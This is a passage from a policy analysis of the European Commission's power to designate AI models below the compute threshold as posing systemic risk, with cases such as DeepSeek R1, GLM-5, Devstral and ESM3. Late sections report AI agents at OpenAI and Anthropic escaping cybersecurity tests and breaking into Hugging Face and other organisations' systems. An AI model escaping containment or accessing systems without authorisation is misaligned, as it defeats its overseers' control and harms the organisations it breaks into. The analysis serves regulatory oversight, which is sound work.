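DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a version of V3 trained to reason step by step, the next month. Both are clearly general-purpose, since they generate text and took far more than 10^23 FLOP to train. The earlier worked example used figures from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) to estimate V3's training compute at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that R1's first round of reinforcement learning took another 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP and suggested doubling this to allow for a second round. The total is then about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the compute threshold. Because R1 comes from V3's initial training run, the Commission would treat the two as one model, and one decision could cover both.

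Some people suspected DeepSeek of understating its costs. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips for V3. To reach 10^25 FLOP in that time, the chips would have had to run at two-thirds of the peak speed that Epoch AI assumes for them, and Epoch AI estimates that they ran at 23 percent. This comparison relies on DeepSeek's count of hours, but Epoch AI found no sign that the count was too low.

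The evidence of R1's capabilities was strong. DeepSeek published results for both R1 and OpenAI's o1 on 11 benchmarks, and o1 scored higher on only six. The think tank Bruegel notes that R1 also reached the top five on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences. Epoch AI still thought o1 was probably a little better overall, because developers tend to publish the comparisons that suit them. Judging by V3, it also estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American companies.

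OpenAI had announced a stronger model, o3, in December 2024 but had not yet released it. Unreleased research models don't count as general-purpose under the Act, so the Commission could reasonably have compared R1 with o1 and ignored o3.

Even without R1's extra training, V3 would have done well under Recital 111, which refers to the capabilities of models above the compute threshold. Epoch AI counts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B among the models above that threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), the Llama model performed no better than V3 despite using 11 times as many chip-hours, on faster chips. The binding test in Article 51 is harder to meet because it refers to the most advanced models, and the Commission would have needed R1's results to meet it.

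Other criteria would have added less. V3 is large by total parameters (671 billion) but not by active parameters (37 billion). The Commission would have had to get the number of registered business users in the EU from DeepSeek, and that number would have missed everyone who ran a downloaded copy. The Commission would also have needed to set up its tests to avoid the token limits that ruined R1's score in the four-benchmark study.

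### What the Commission said about DeepSeek

The Commission's first public comments were general. In January 2025, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews that the AI Act should reassure people that services offered in the EU would respect its rules. A few months later, Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* reported him as saying that DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute", and that the AI Office could designate models based on their capabilities. Pinsent Masons thought it highly likely that the Commission would consider designating DeepSeek's model regardless of its compute. In *DeepSeek*, the American think tank CSIS expected the treatment of models like R1 to be one of the AI Office's first key decisions on interpreting the Act.

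An internal document obtained by MLex shows that the AI Office was monitoring DeepSeek closely. The Office's concerns included government surveillance and a technology race that might lead competitors to neglect safety. Neither would have been a good basis for designation. Surveillance is mainly a risk of using DeepSeek's own app and servers, since a company can run the downloaded model without sending data to China. The race depends on how other developers react. To show a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, the Commission would have done better to test how much R1 helped with tasks such as cyberattacks.

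The Commission had no power to designate models until 2 August 2025. By then DeepSeek's R1 was more than six months old, and OpenAI released GPT-5 that same month. The Commission would have had to compare R1 with newer models such as GPT-5, so its best evidence for designating R1 had already lost much of its value. DeepSeek could also have argued that it had until August 2027 to comply, because it had released R1 before the duties for model providers began.

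### An efficient model from 2026

GLM-5, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released with open weights in February 2026, has a similar profile. The company reported 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens, which implies about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. This estimate covers only the initial training run. If later training added 46 percent more compute, the model would pass 10^25 FLOP and its provider would have to notify the Commission.

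Companies like Zhipu AI have a strong incentive to use compute efficiently. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a year as Zhipu AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, combined. But GLM-5 is a weaker candidate for designation in December 2026 than it was in February, for the same reason that R1 was weaker by August 2025. The Commission would have the best chance of designating an efficient model if it started work within weeks of the model's release.

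The Commission would also have to be careful with outside estimates of compute. When a developer discloses nothing about training, Epoch AI estimates the compute from the model's benchmark results. This is reasonable for a typical model, but it can't identify an unusually efficient one, because a high score leads to a high estimate. If a model had reached the frontier with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the estimate would be far too high. The Commission could then wrongly conclude that the model was above the threshold and that its provider had failed to notify the Commission, when the model was actually a candidate for designation.

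### Apple's iPadOS as a precedent for missing a threshold

The Commission has already used the Digital Markets Act to designate a service that fell below a numerical threshold. Apple's tablet operating system, iPadOS, had fewer than 45 million monthly end-users, the number at which that law presumes a platform is an important gateway. The European Commission's *Case DMA.100047* (2023), which opened the investigation into iPadOS, explains that the Commission could still designate it if Apple had a significant impact on the internal market, iPadOS was an important gateway, and Apple's position was entrenched and durable, or soon would be.

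The Commission designated iPadOS in April 2024, after eight months. Pinsent Masons' *European Commission makes first ‘qualitative’ designation under Digital Markets Act* gives the Commission's main reasons. iPadOS had 11 times the threshold number of business users, and its number of end-users was close to the threshold and likely to rise. Consumers found it hard to leave because iPads work so closely with Apple's other products, and businesses found it hard because those consumers were valuable and iPads mattered for some uses, such as games.

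The Commission could structure a decision on a model like R1 similarly. It would state which threshold the model missed and by how much, then explain which other criteria made up for the shortfall. It would treat low compute as one factor to weigh, as it did the low number of end-users in Apple's case.

The Commission has also declined to designate services that met the Digital Markets Act's thresholds. Apple Ads and Apple Maps had both met them by November 2025 (European Commission, *Commission receives notifications from Apple under the Digital Markets Act*, 2025). In February 2026, after Apple had argued that neither service was an important gateway, the Commission announced that it would not designate them (European Commission, *Commission finds that Apple Ads and Apple Maps should not be designated*, 2026). Apple's argument resembles one that a provider could make to rebut the AI Act's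 presumption based on compute.

The analogy has limits. iPadOS narrowly missed one threshold and far exceeded the other, whereas R1 used less than half the compute set by the only threshold that creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities. The three requirements for a gateway concern market power, so they don't help determine how close a model must be to the frontier. The Digital Markets Act also lets the Commission consider "some or all" of the factors it lists, while Annex XIII requires it to consider all of them. Unlike the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act provides for a formal market investigation, with a target of 12 months.

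The Commission was also familiar with Apple, which it had designated for three other services on the day it opened the iPadOS case. The AI Office would be much less familiar with a small developer that has one model. The precedent therefore helps most with how to write a decision and least with whether the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in Article 51(1)(a), which a court would examine first.

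### A small model trained for long tasks

Mistral, a French developer, released Devstral Small 2, a model for software agents, in December 2025. It has 24 billion parameters, few enough to run on a powerful personal computer. A dense model of that size would need about 69 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, nearly five times as many as V3 was trained on, so Devstral Small 2 is very probably below the compute threshold.

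Specialisation alone would not exclude such a model from the general-purpose class. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a Q&A from spring 2025, states that a model can show significant generality even if its developer has made it particularly good at tasks in one domain. A programming model that can also write letters, summarise reports and answer questions would normally qualify as general-purpose.

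The same document lists scalability and scaffolding among the ways a model below the threshold may pose systemic risk. Both apply to a small agentic model, because a user can run many copies cheaply and connect them to tools. A criminal could do so on rented machines without the developer knowing.

Mistral reported that Devstral Small 2 solved 68.0 percent of the problems in the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic had reported 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 a month earlier. Both companies ran their own tests, so some of the gap may come from different scaffolds, but 13 points is still a large gap. The results show that Devstral Small 2 can work as an agent, but not that it can handle tasks lasting days, because most of the bugs would take an experienced programmer less than an hour to fix.

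On this evidence, the Commission would have little basis for designating Devstral Small 2. To make a case, it would need to compare the model with the current leaders on much longer tasks, with equal budgets and equally good scaffolds. If a small model matched the leaders on those tasks, the Commission could argue that the model's autonomy outweighed its poorer general knowledge. Designation would then require the provider to test the model with the tools that customers are likely to give it.

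Designation is also harder when one company trains the original model and another trains it further for agentic work. Suppose the second company turns a mediocre agent into an excellent one using only 5 percent of the original compute. The second company would not normally become a provider under the Commission's one-third rule of thumb, and the original developer's model would lack the ability that worried the Commission. The Commission could depart from this rule, which is only indicative, but it would have to explain why.

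### A popular model of modest ability

Designating a model for its reach would depend on a broad reading of the words "or an impact" in Article 51, which the Commission's questions and answers support. They describe systemic-risk models as either very capable or having a significant impact on the internal market "for other reasons", and they list the number of users among the grounds for designation. This suggests that the Commission would be willing to try designating a model for its reach, but the questions and answers would not bind a court that preferred the narrower reading.

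Small open-weight models are the likeliest to have this combination of wide use and modest ability, because they are cheap to run and easy to build into products. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes European companies moving some of their work to Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen family. The German engineering company Siemens is adding Qwen models to software that manufacturers use to manage their products. An Estonian company, Floxy, reportedly cut its costs by about 92 percent by moving to DeepSeek-V3. (Huxiu also states that any leading Chinese model with at least 70 billion parameters has systemic-risk duties, but the Act contains no such rule.)

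These examples show adoption, but not how many users any one model has. The Commission designates models individually, and Qwen is a family of many models in different sizes. Suppose 12,000 EU businesses had registered to use a family of six separately trained models, with 2,000 on each. No single model would reach the figure of 10,000 business users in Annex XIII, even though the family as a whole would exceed it.

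If one model did stand out, the strongest argument for designating it would be a flaw that spread into many products. A model that regularly wrote insecure code, for example, could leave the same weakness in thousands of companies' software. Designation would require the provider to look for such flaws and report serious incidents. But older and weaker models also write insecure code, so under Hacker and colleagues' middle position, the risk would not be specific to high-impact capabilities.

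### ESM3, a protein-design model

ESM3, from the American company EvolutionaryScale, works with a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional shape and biological function. A user supplies some of this information and the model fills in the rest. It can, for example, propose a new sequence for a protein with a desired shape. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download for research. Versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through the company's servers, which filter requests for safety.

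*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Act should cover models like ESM3 but probably doesn't. Annex XIII names biological sequences as a type of input or output to consider, and Recital 110 mentions lower barriers to weapons development. But ESM3 would first have to count as general-purpose, and the guidelines' test for that emphasises language. According to the guidelines, no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities, and their examples of models that aren't general-purpose include models of physical systems.

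The Act itself is less clear. ESM3 can generate sequences, predict shapes, label functions and improve a design over several rounds, which could count as "a wide range of distinct tasks" within biology. Even its smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, more than the billion that Recital 98 treats as a sign of generality. According to the Commission's earlier questions and answers, a single kind of data can be enough if it is sufficiently flexible, although the examples given are text, audio, images and video. The guidelines aren't binding, so the Commission could take a broader view in a particular case, but the provider would certainly quote them in court.

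Qureshi and colleagues also state that the smallest version took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train, ten times the 10^23 in the guidelines' test. This figure almost certainly belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version. By the usual approximation, one pass through the 771 billion training tokens takes this much compute:

- 1.4 billion parameters: 6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP
- 98 billion parameters: 6 × (98 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP

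The smallest version would need about 165 passes to reach 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, while the largest would need between two and three. The open model therefore probably fails both the compute and language parts of the guidelines' test. Qureshi and colleagues worry most about this version because anyone can run it without EvolutionaryScale's filters.

### How much does ESM3 add to biological risk?

Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of these steps easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. They based this on the model's documentation, not on experiments.

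Qureshi and colleagues also report a contrary view. In *The reality of AI and biorisk* (2025), Peppin and colleagues consider current biological tools unlikely to add much to real-world risk, and point out that few reliable models of that risk exist. Qureshi and colleagues answer that small improvements at several steps can add up. An attacker with a 50 percent chance at each of seven independent steps would have a 0.8 percent chance of completing all seven. Raising the chance at four of those steps to 60 percent would double the overall chance to 1.6 percent.

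The same arithmetic shows why the sceptics may be right. If one of the other three steps, such as obtaining dangerous materials, had only a 1 percent chance of success, the overall chance would still double, but only to about one in 3,000. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their method simplifies practical barriers like these. The Commission would need laboratory evidence or expert trials to show how much difference the model makes.

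They propose four remedies, which could be combined:

- **Designate ESM3 under the present Act.** The Commission would read "generality" broadly and then apply Annex XIII.
- **Revise the guidelines.** The Commission could drop the language requirement, add an exception to it, or accept models that do many distinct tasks within one specialised field.
- **Amend the Act** so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model that isn't general-purpose.
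- **Use other EU laws,** such as export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, or the proposed Biotech Act.

Qureshi and colleagues regard designation as the easiest short-term remedy and would prefer to combine it with new guidelines. Revising the guidelines first would be safer, because otherwise the Commission's decision would have to contradict its own published position. Even then, the Commission would have to show more than that the model is dangerous, and Qureshi and colleagues rely mainly on the help ESM3 might give an attacker. Point (d) of Annex XIII seems to allow the Commission to compare ESM3 with other protein models, but ESM3 dates from 2024 and would have to match newer ones.

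EvolutionaryScale might also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. That argument would be weaker for versions it sells to drug companies. An amendment would most securely settle whether such models are general enough to count as general-purpose, but it would take years. Export controls could be quicker, but they would not stop an attacker already in the EU.

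### What designation can achieve once weights are public

A model is easier to designate if its weights are public, because the AI Office can count the parameters, run any benchmark, try different scaffolds and retrain the model without asking the provider. Some of this work may have begun. Chang (2026), in *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models*, reported in October that the EU was testing open-weight models to learn their abilities and limits, as part of its response to AI cybersecurity risks.

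Controlling the model is much harder. Suppose the Commission designated R1 and DeepSeek's tests then showed that the model gave attackers substantial help in finding software flaws. DeepSeek could add filters to its own app, warn the companies that use the model and release a safer version. But it could not change the copies on other people's computers, and anyone with a copy could retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Apple had far more control over iPadOS. The European Commission's *Apple’s operating system iPadOS must comply with all relevant obligations* (2024) required Apple to allow other app stores and a choice of default browser, which Apple could do through a software update.

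The four duties in Article 55 would therefore not be equally useful. Evaluating the model would be as useful as evaluating a closed one, and perhaps more so, since thousands of companies might be running it without testing it themselves. The provider could report incidents that others told it about, but it couldn't see how people used downloaded copies. Protecting the published weights from theft would be pointless, although the provider's unreleased models would still need protection.

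The Commission can also restrict a model's availability. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists this among the powers the Commission gained in August. Removing the weights from the main download sites would slow new users, particularly companies that want to comply with the law, but determined attackers would find another copy.

Enforcing the rules against a foreign developer would also be difficult. Designation ends the open-source exemption from appointing an EU representative, so DeepSeek would have to appoint one as a contact for the AI Office, but it might not comply. In January 2025, a commentator quoted by Euronews asked whether a company with no legal presence in Europe would pay a fine. A provider could also withdraw from the EU market. If it did, a European company that built the model into a product and sold it in the EU could become the model's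 provider under the Commission's guidelines, with duties it might be unable to meet.

The think tank CERRE (2025) argues that the Act assumes a fairly simple chain from model to system to user, while developers now build on each other's open models and combine several in one product. A designation applies to only one model, so if another company distilled R1 into a model of its own, the decision on R1 wouldn't cover the new model, however much of R1's ability it had acquired.

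Timing matters more than any of these limits. The Commission's questions and answers suggest that providers of open systemic-risk models may need to assess and reduce risks before releasing the weights. A provider whose model is above 10^25 FLOP knows in advance that this applies to it, but a provider below the threshold has no such duty until the Commission designates its model, which can't happen while the model is still in research. If the provider publishes the weights as soon as the research phase ends, designation will come too late to affect the release.

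The Commission has a better opportunity to designate a model when its provider sells access first and considers publishing the weights later. The larger versions of ESM3 fit this case. If they counted as general-purpose and the Commission designated them now, EvolutionaryScale would have to assess the risks of publishing their weights while it could still decide not to.

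## Why has the designation power been little used?

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of the Commission designating any model under Annex XIII, although it has had the power for sixteen months. It hasn't explained why, but the best-supported explanations are that it had no investigative powers until August 2026 and that the compute threshold already covers nearly all the leading models. Since August, the AI Office has concentrated on those models, particularly after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. Designation would have added little in those cases, because the models involved were probably already in the systemic-risk class.

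### The public record

The public record contains no designation, qualified alert or list of systemic-risk models. The Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act in August 2026 and announced the decision the same day. It would probably announce a designation under the AI Act just as promptly.

An alert would be easier to miss, because the scientific panel sends it to the AI Office, not the public. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from 25 November 2026, mentions no alerts. By then the panel had contributed questions to the AI Office's inquiries and was still defining the scope of its first projects, on subjects such as evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control.

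It is harder to explain why the Commission has not published a list of systemic-risk models, since dozens of models probably belong on it. The Act sets no deadline, and the Commission may still be deciding which releases count as one model or what it must keep confidential. Until the list is published, companies that build on a model have no official list to check for its status.

### Seven possible explanations

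Because the Commission has given no reason, each explanation combines something on record with an inference.

| Explanation | On record | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Missing powers | The Commission couldn't demand information or fine providers until August 2026 | It saw little point in designating models earlier |
| The threshold covers the frontier | Dozens of models exceed 10^25 FLOP | Few models below it are good enough to designate |
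| No notifications from below | Providers under the threshold need not contact the Commission | The Commission may miss candidates |
| No method | The Commission hasn't adopted one for Annex XIII | It is waiting for one |
| Few staff | The AI safety unit has about 40 people | Designation has a low priority |
| Risk in court | Nobody has tested the legal standard | The Commission fears losing |
| Political pressure | Fears about competitiveness have slowed the Act's implementation | They have also discouraged designation |

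### Only four months with full powers

The Commission could designate models from 2 August 2025, but for the first year it couldn't compel providers to cooperate. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the journalist 高 (2026) describes that year as an adjustment period. During that period, a provider could have refused to supply its user numbers and ignored the duties that follow designation without any immediate risk of a fine.

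Article 90, which governs alerts, is in the same chapter as the investigative powers, so it too seems to have applied only from August 2026. If so, the Commission did not delay any alerts by waiting until June to appoint the panel.

The European Commission also said in its FAQ that it would spend the first year on technical exchanges to help providers comply, and would treat them as acting in good faith if they initially fell short of the Code of Practice. This is the closest thing to an official reason for the power's limited use, but it concerns enforcement in general and doesn't mention designation.

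Four months is a short time for a decision of this kind. The Commission took eight months to designate Apple's iPadOS under the Digital Markets Act, even though it already knew Apple well. At the same pace, a case opened on 2 August 2026 would end in April 2027.

The best models could improve a lot in that time. EU courts judge a decision by the facts at the time the Commission adopted it, so a model must still be close to the best when the case ends. Suppose a small model matches the leader's time horizon on the first day, and the leading horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months. Eight months later, the leader's horizon is 2^(8/3.6), or about 4.7, times as long as the small model's. To designate an efficient model, the Commission may have to finish within two or three months.

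Missing powers are only part of the explanation, however. The AI Office could test models with public weights, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Zhipu AI's GLM-5, without anyone's permission. It could have measured GLM-5 as soon as the model came out in February 2026, but no public information shows whether it did.

### Does the compute threshold already cover the frontier?

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The total is probably much higher now. According to Epoch AI, the first model above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI extrapolated past trends to project about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. All of these would also exceed the EU's threshold.

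The legal count would differ from Epoch AI's. Some of the models Epoch counts may not be on the EU market, some may be versions that the Commission counts as one model, and some of the compute figures are rough. Still, the leading developers now train models using well over 10^25 FLOP.

The main reason is probably that few models are left to designate. A designated model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and the Act already presumes that almost all such models belong in the systemic-risk class. That leaves a small group of unusually efficient, distilled or specialised models, each of which may be close to the frontier for only a few months. Even an active regulator might designate only one or two a year.

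The fixed threshold may also leave the AI Office less time to examine models below it. As training budgets grow, more models pass 10^25 FLOP while remaining well behind the most capable ones, and the Office has to handle their providers' notifications and rebuttals.

### Why the Commission has to find candidates itself

The Commission doesn't expect providers below the threshold to contact it, so a company that used 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model can release it without telling the AI Office anything about its capabilities.

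The Commission's position has a good practical justification. A developer can estimate its compute before training starts, but it can't know then how its model will compare with unreleased rivals. If the law expected every small developer to make that comparison, many would have to test their models against a changing standard just to learn which rules applied. The Commission's approach spares them this, but leaves the AI Office to find the models that might warrant designation.

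The Office has some new sources of information. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure tool for whistleblowers at model providers and a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. But both are for reporting possible violations, and a provider doesn't break any rule by making a very capable model with little compute. A whistleblower could still reveal that a company had understated its compute, which would be a failure to notify.

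Technical documentation may be more useful. Every provider of a general-purpose model without an open-source exemption must record the model's parameter count and training compute, and the AI Office can now request these records. They would help the Office identify models just below the compute threshold. For exempt open-source models, it would have to rely on public information, which is often good, or on voluntary answers from providers.

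### Missing methods and limited staff

The European Commission hasn't adopted a method for measuring any of the Annex XIII criteria. It says one of the scientific panel's main tasks is to advise on classification and on evaluation methods, so the panel could propose one. But in late November the panel was still deciding the scope of its work on evaluations.

Much of the guidance work in the meantime has concerned models already classified as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how a provider should divide responsibility for systemic risk among its own staff. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about who is qualified and independent enough to test these models. The European AI Office also arranged a workshop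 on "embedded evaluations" of them. This work would be useful after a designation, but it doesn't help decide which models to designate.

The lack of a measurement method makes designation harder but does not legally prevent it. The Commission could explain its measurements in the decision itself, as it explained its reasons for designating iPadOS. The first decision would take longer, and the provider would have more to challenge.

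Staffing is a more general constraint. A New York Times investigation, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), reported that limits on staff and budget had hampered enforcement and that the AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people. That is little more than one person for each of the 33 models in Epoch AI's count, and the unit has other work too. The Commission has begun to add expertise, announcing in August that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, would advise the Office on subjects including model testing.

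A shortage of staff explains the lack of designation decisions better than it would explain a lack of screening. At the limits Hobbhahn and colleagues suggested for their benchmark tests, the Office could screen 20 candidates for about $20,000 and 60 working days. Designation takes more work, because the Office must then compare the best candidate with the leading models on long tasks, hear the provider and write a decision that can survive in court. With few staff, it makes sense to work first on models that are classified as systemic-risk without a designation.

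### Courts and politics

A provider could challenge the first designation in the General Court on several untested points, including what "equivalent" means and whether a model's reach alone can justify designation. If the Commission lost, the ruling could narrow the power for every later case. The 2025 rulings on the Digital Services Act's fees showed that the Commission can lose because of a procedural mistake.

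No official is known to have cited legal risk as a reason for not designating a model. The Commission also seems willing to accept some legal risk, since it is pursuing OpenAI and Anthropic on a reading of the Act that lawyers openly dispute. Only a court can settle what Article 51 means, so avoiding a case leaves its meaning uncertain.

The evidence of political pressure is stronger, but it doesn't concern designation directly. According to Uuk's summary, the New York Times reported that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation, and that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not yet decided whether to increase regulation. In its FAQ, the Commission promises a "simple and innovation friendly" implementation and describes relief for smaller companies. Designating low-compute models would often put new duties on smaller developers, which would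 be hard to reconcile with that promise.

Other evidence points against a political explanation. The 2026 amendments left the designation power intact. The Commission designated ChatGPT in August despite American opposition to European technology rules, and Commissioner Henna Virkkunen has said that it will keep enforcing the AI Act. Politics may have affected how quickly the AI Office grew and how much work it took on, but there is no evidence that anyone blocked a particular designation.

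### What the AI Office did in 2026

The Office first used its new powers in the last week of August. Virkkunen described the requests for information in an interview reported in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models received questions about three subjects:

- how they protect their models from theft, whether by people or by AI;
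- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with those evaluators' safety recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The Office didn't send these questions to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some of them. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, all of which either hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions. If a company ignores a formal request, the Commission can send a second one and then impose a fine.

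By then the Office was also dealing with an emergency. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with its testing partner that had left the models connected to the internet (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

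Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Office, with help from the scientific panel, asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security.

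*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that a formal investigation could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

### Would designation have helped after the summer's incidents?

Designating OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models would probably not add to the companies' duties, because designation brings the same duties as passing the compute threshold. The companies don't publish their training compute, but these models almost certainly exceed 10^25 FLOP. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act, which suggests the company accepted that it had reporting duties.

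The main dispute is whether the Act applies to models during testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model is on the market. Barry Scannell, a lawyer quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, thinks the Act clearly doesn't cover such activity. He says its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests.

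An unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official argued that the Act can be enforced once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

The Commission's FAQ gives that argument some support. It says that a company's internal use of a model can count as placing it on the market if the use affects the rights of people in the EU. It also says that the duty to assess systemic risks covers risks from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. However, Article 2(8) has an exception only for testing in real-world conditions, and an accidental escape is hard to describe as such a test.

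The strength of the Commission's case may differ from model to model. Faisal names the Anthropic models as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased test model. The case is stronger for a model that was already on sale, because its provider then had continuing duties to assess its risks. It is weaker for an unreleased model, unless that model came from the same initial training run as a released one and so counts as the same model.

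The Commission can't designate a model that is still in research, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes such models.

Designation would have mattered if a smaller model had been responsible. Suppose a released version of the fictional Tarn-3, trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, had broken into a company's servers. Without a designation, its provider, Tarn, would have had no duty under Article 55 to look for that risk beforehand, report the incident or secure the model against theft. A designation after the break-in would impose these duties only from then on.

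### What the critics want

Most published criticism is about slow enforcement, not unused designations. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such a fast-moving field. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, and urged the AI Office to be more active. Both his complaint and Euractiv's report could be true if OpenAI notified the Office only after publishing the post.

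The Commission says that the law is strong enough and that it has started using it. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports the EU's argument that the Act forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of large fines or even bans. That is true for models classed as posing systemic risk, but it doesn't address the concern about capable models below the compute threshold.

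One argument for using Annex XIII sooner is that a designation can't withdraw weights that a developer has already published. Another is that the AI Office will learn how to run these cases only by running one. The panel's experts also told Virkkunen in October that leading developers were building more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might be going unreported. If companies with clear reporting duties are leaving incidents unreported, the Office is likely to hear even less from developers that have no such duties.

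The argument for waiting is that the Office has more urgent work. Its safety unit has about 40 people, so preparing a designation would mean taking staff from its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic. Those inquiries concern models that have already broken into other organisations' systems, while no model below the threshold is publicly known to have done anything comparable. Screening small models as they come out would take much less work, and would let the Office move quickly if one of them matched the leading models.
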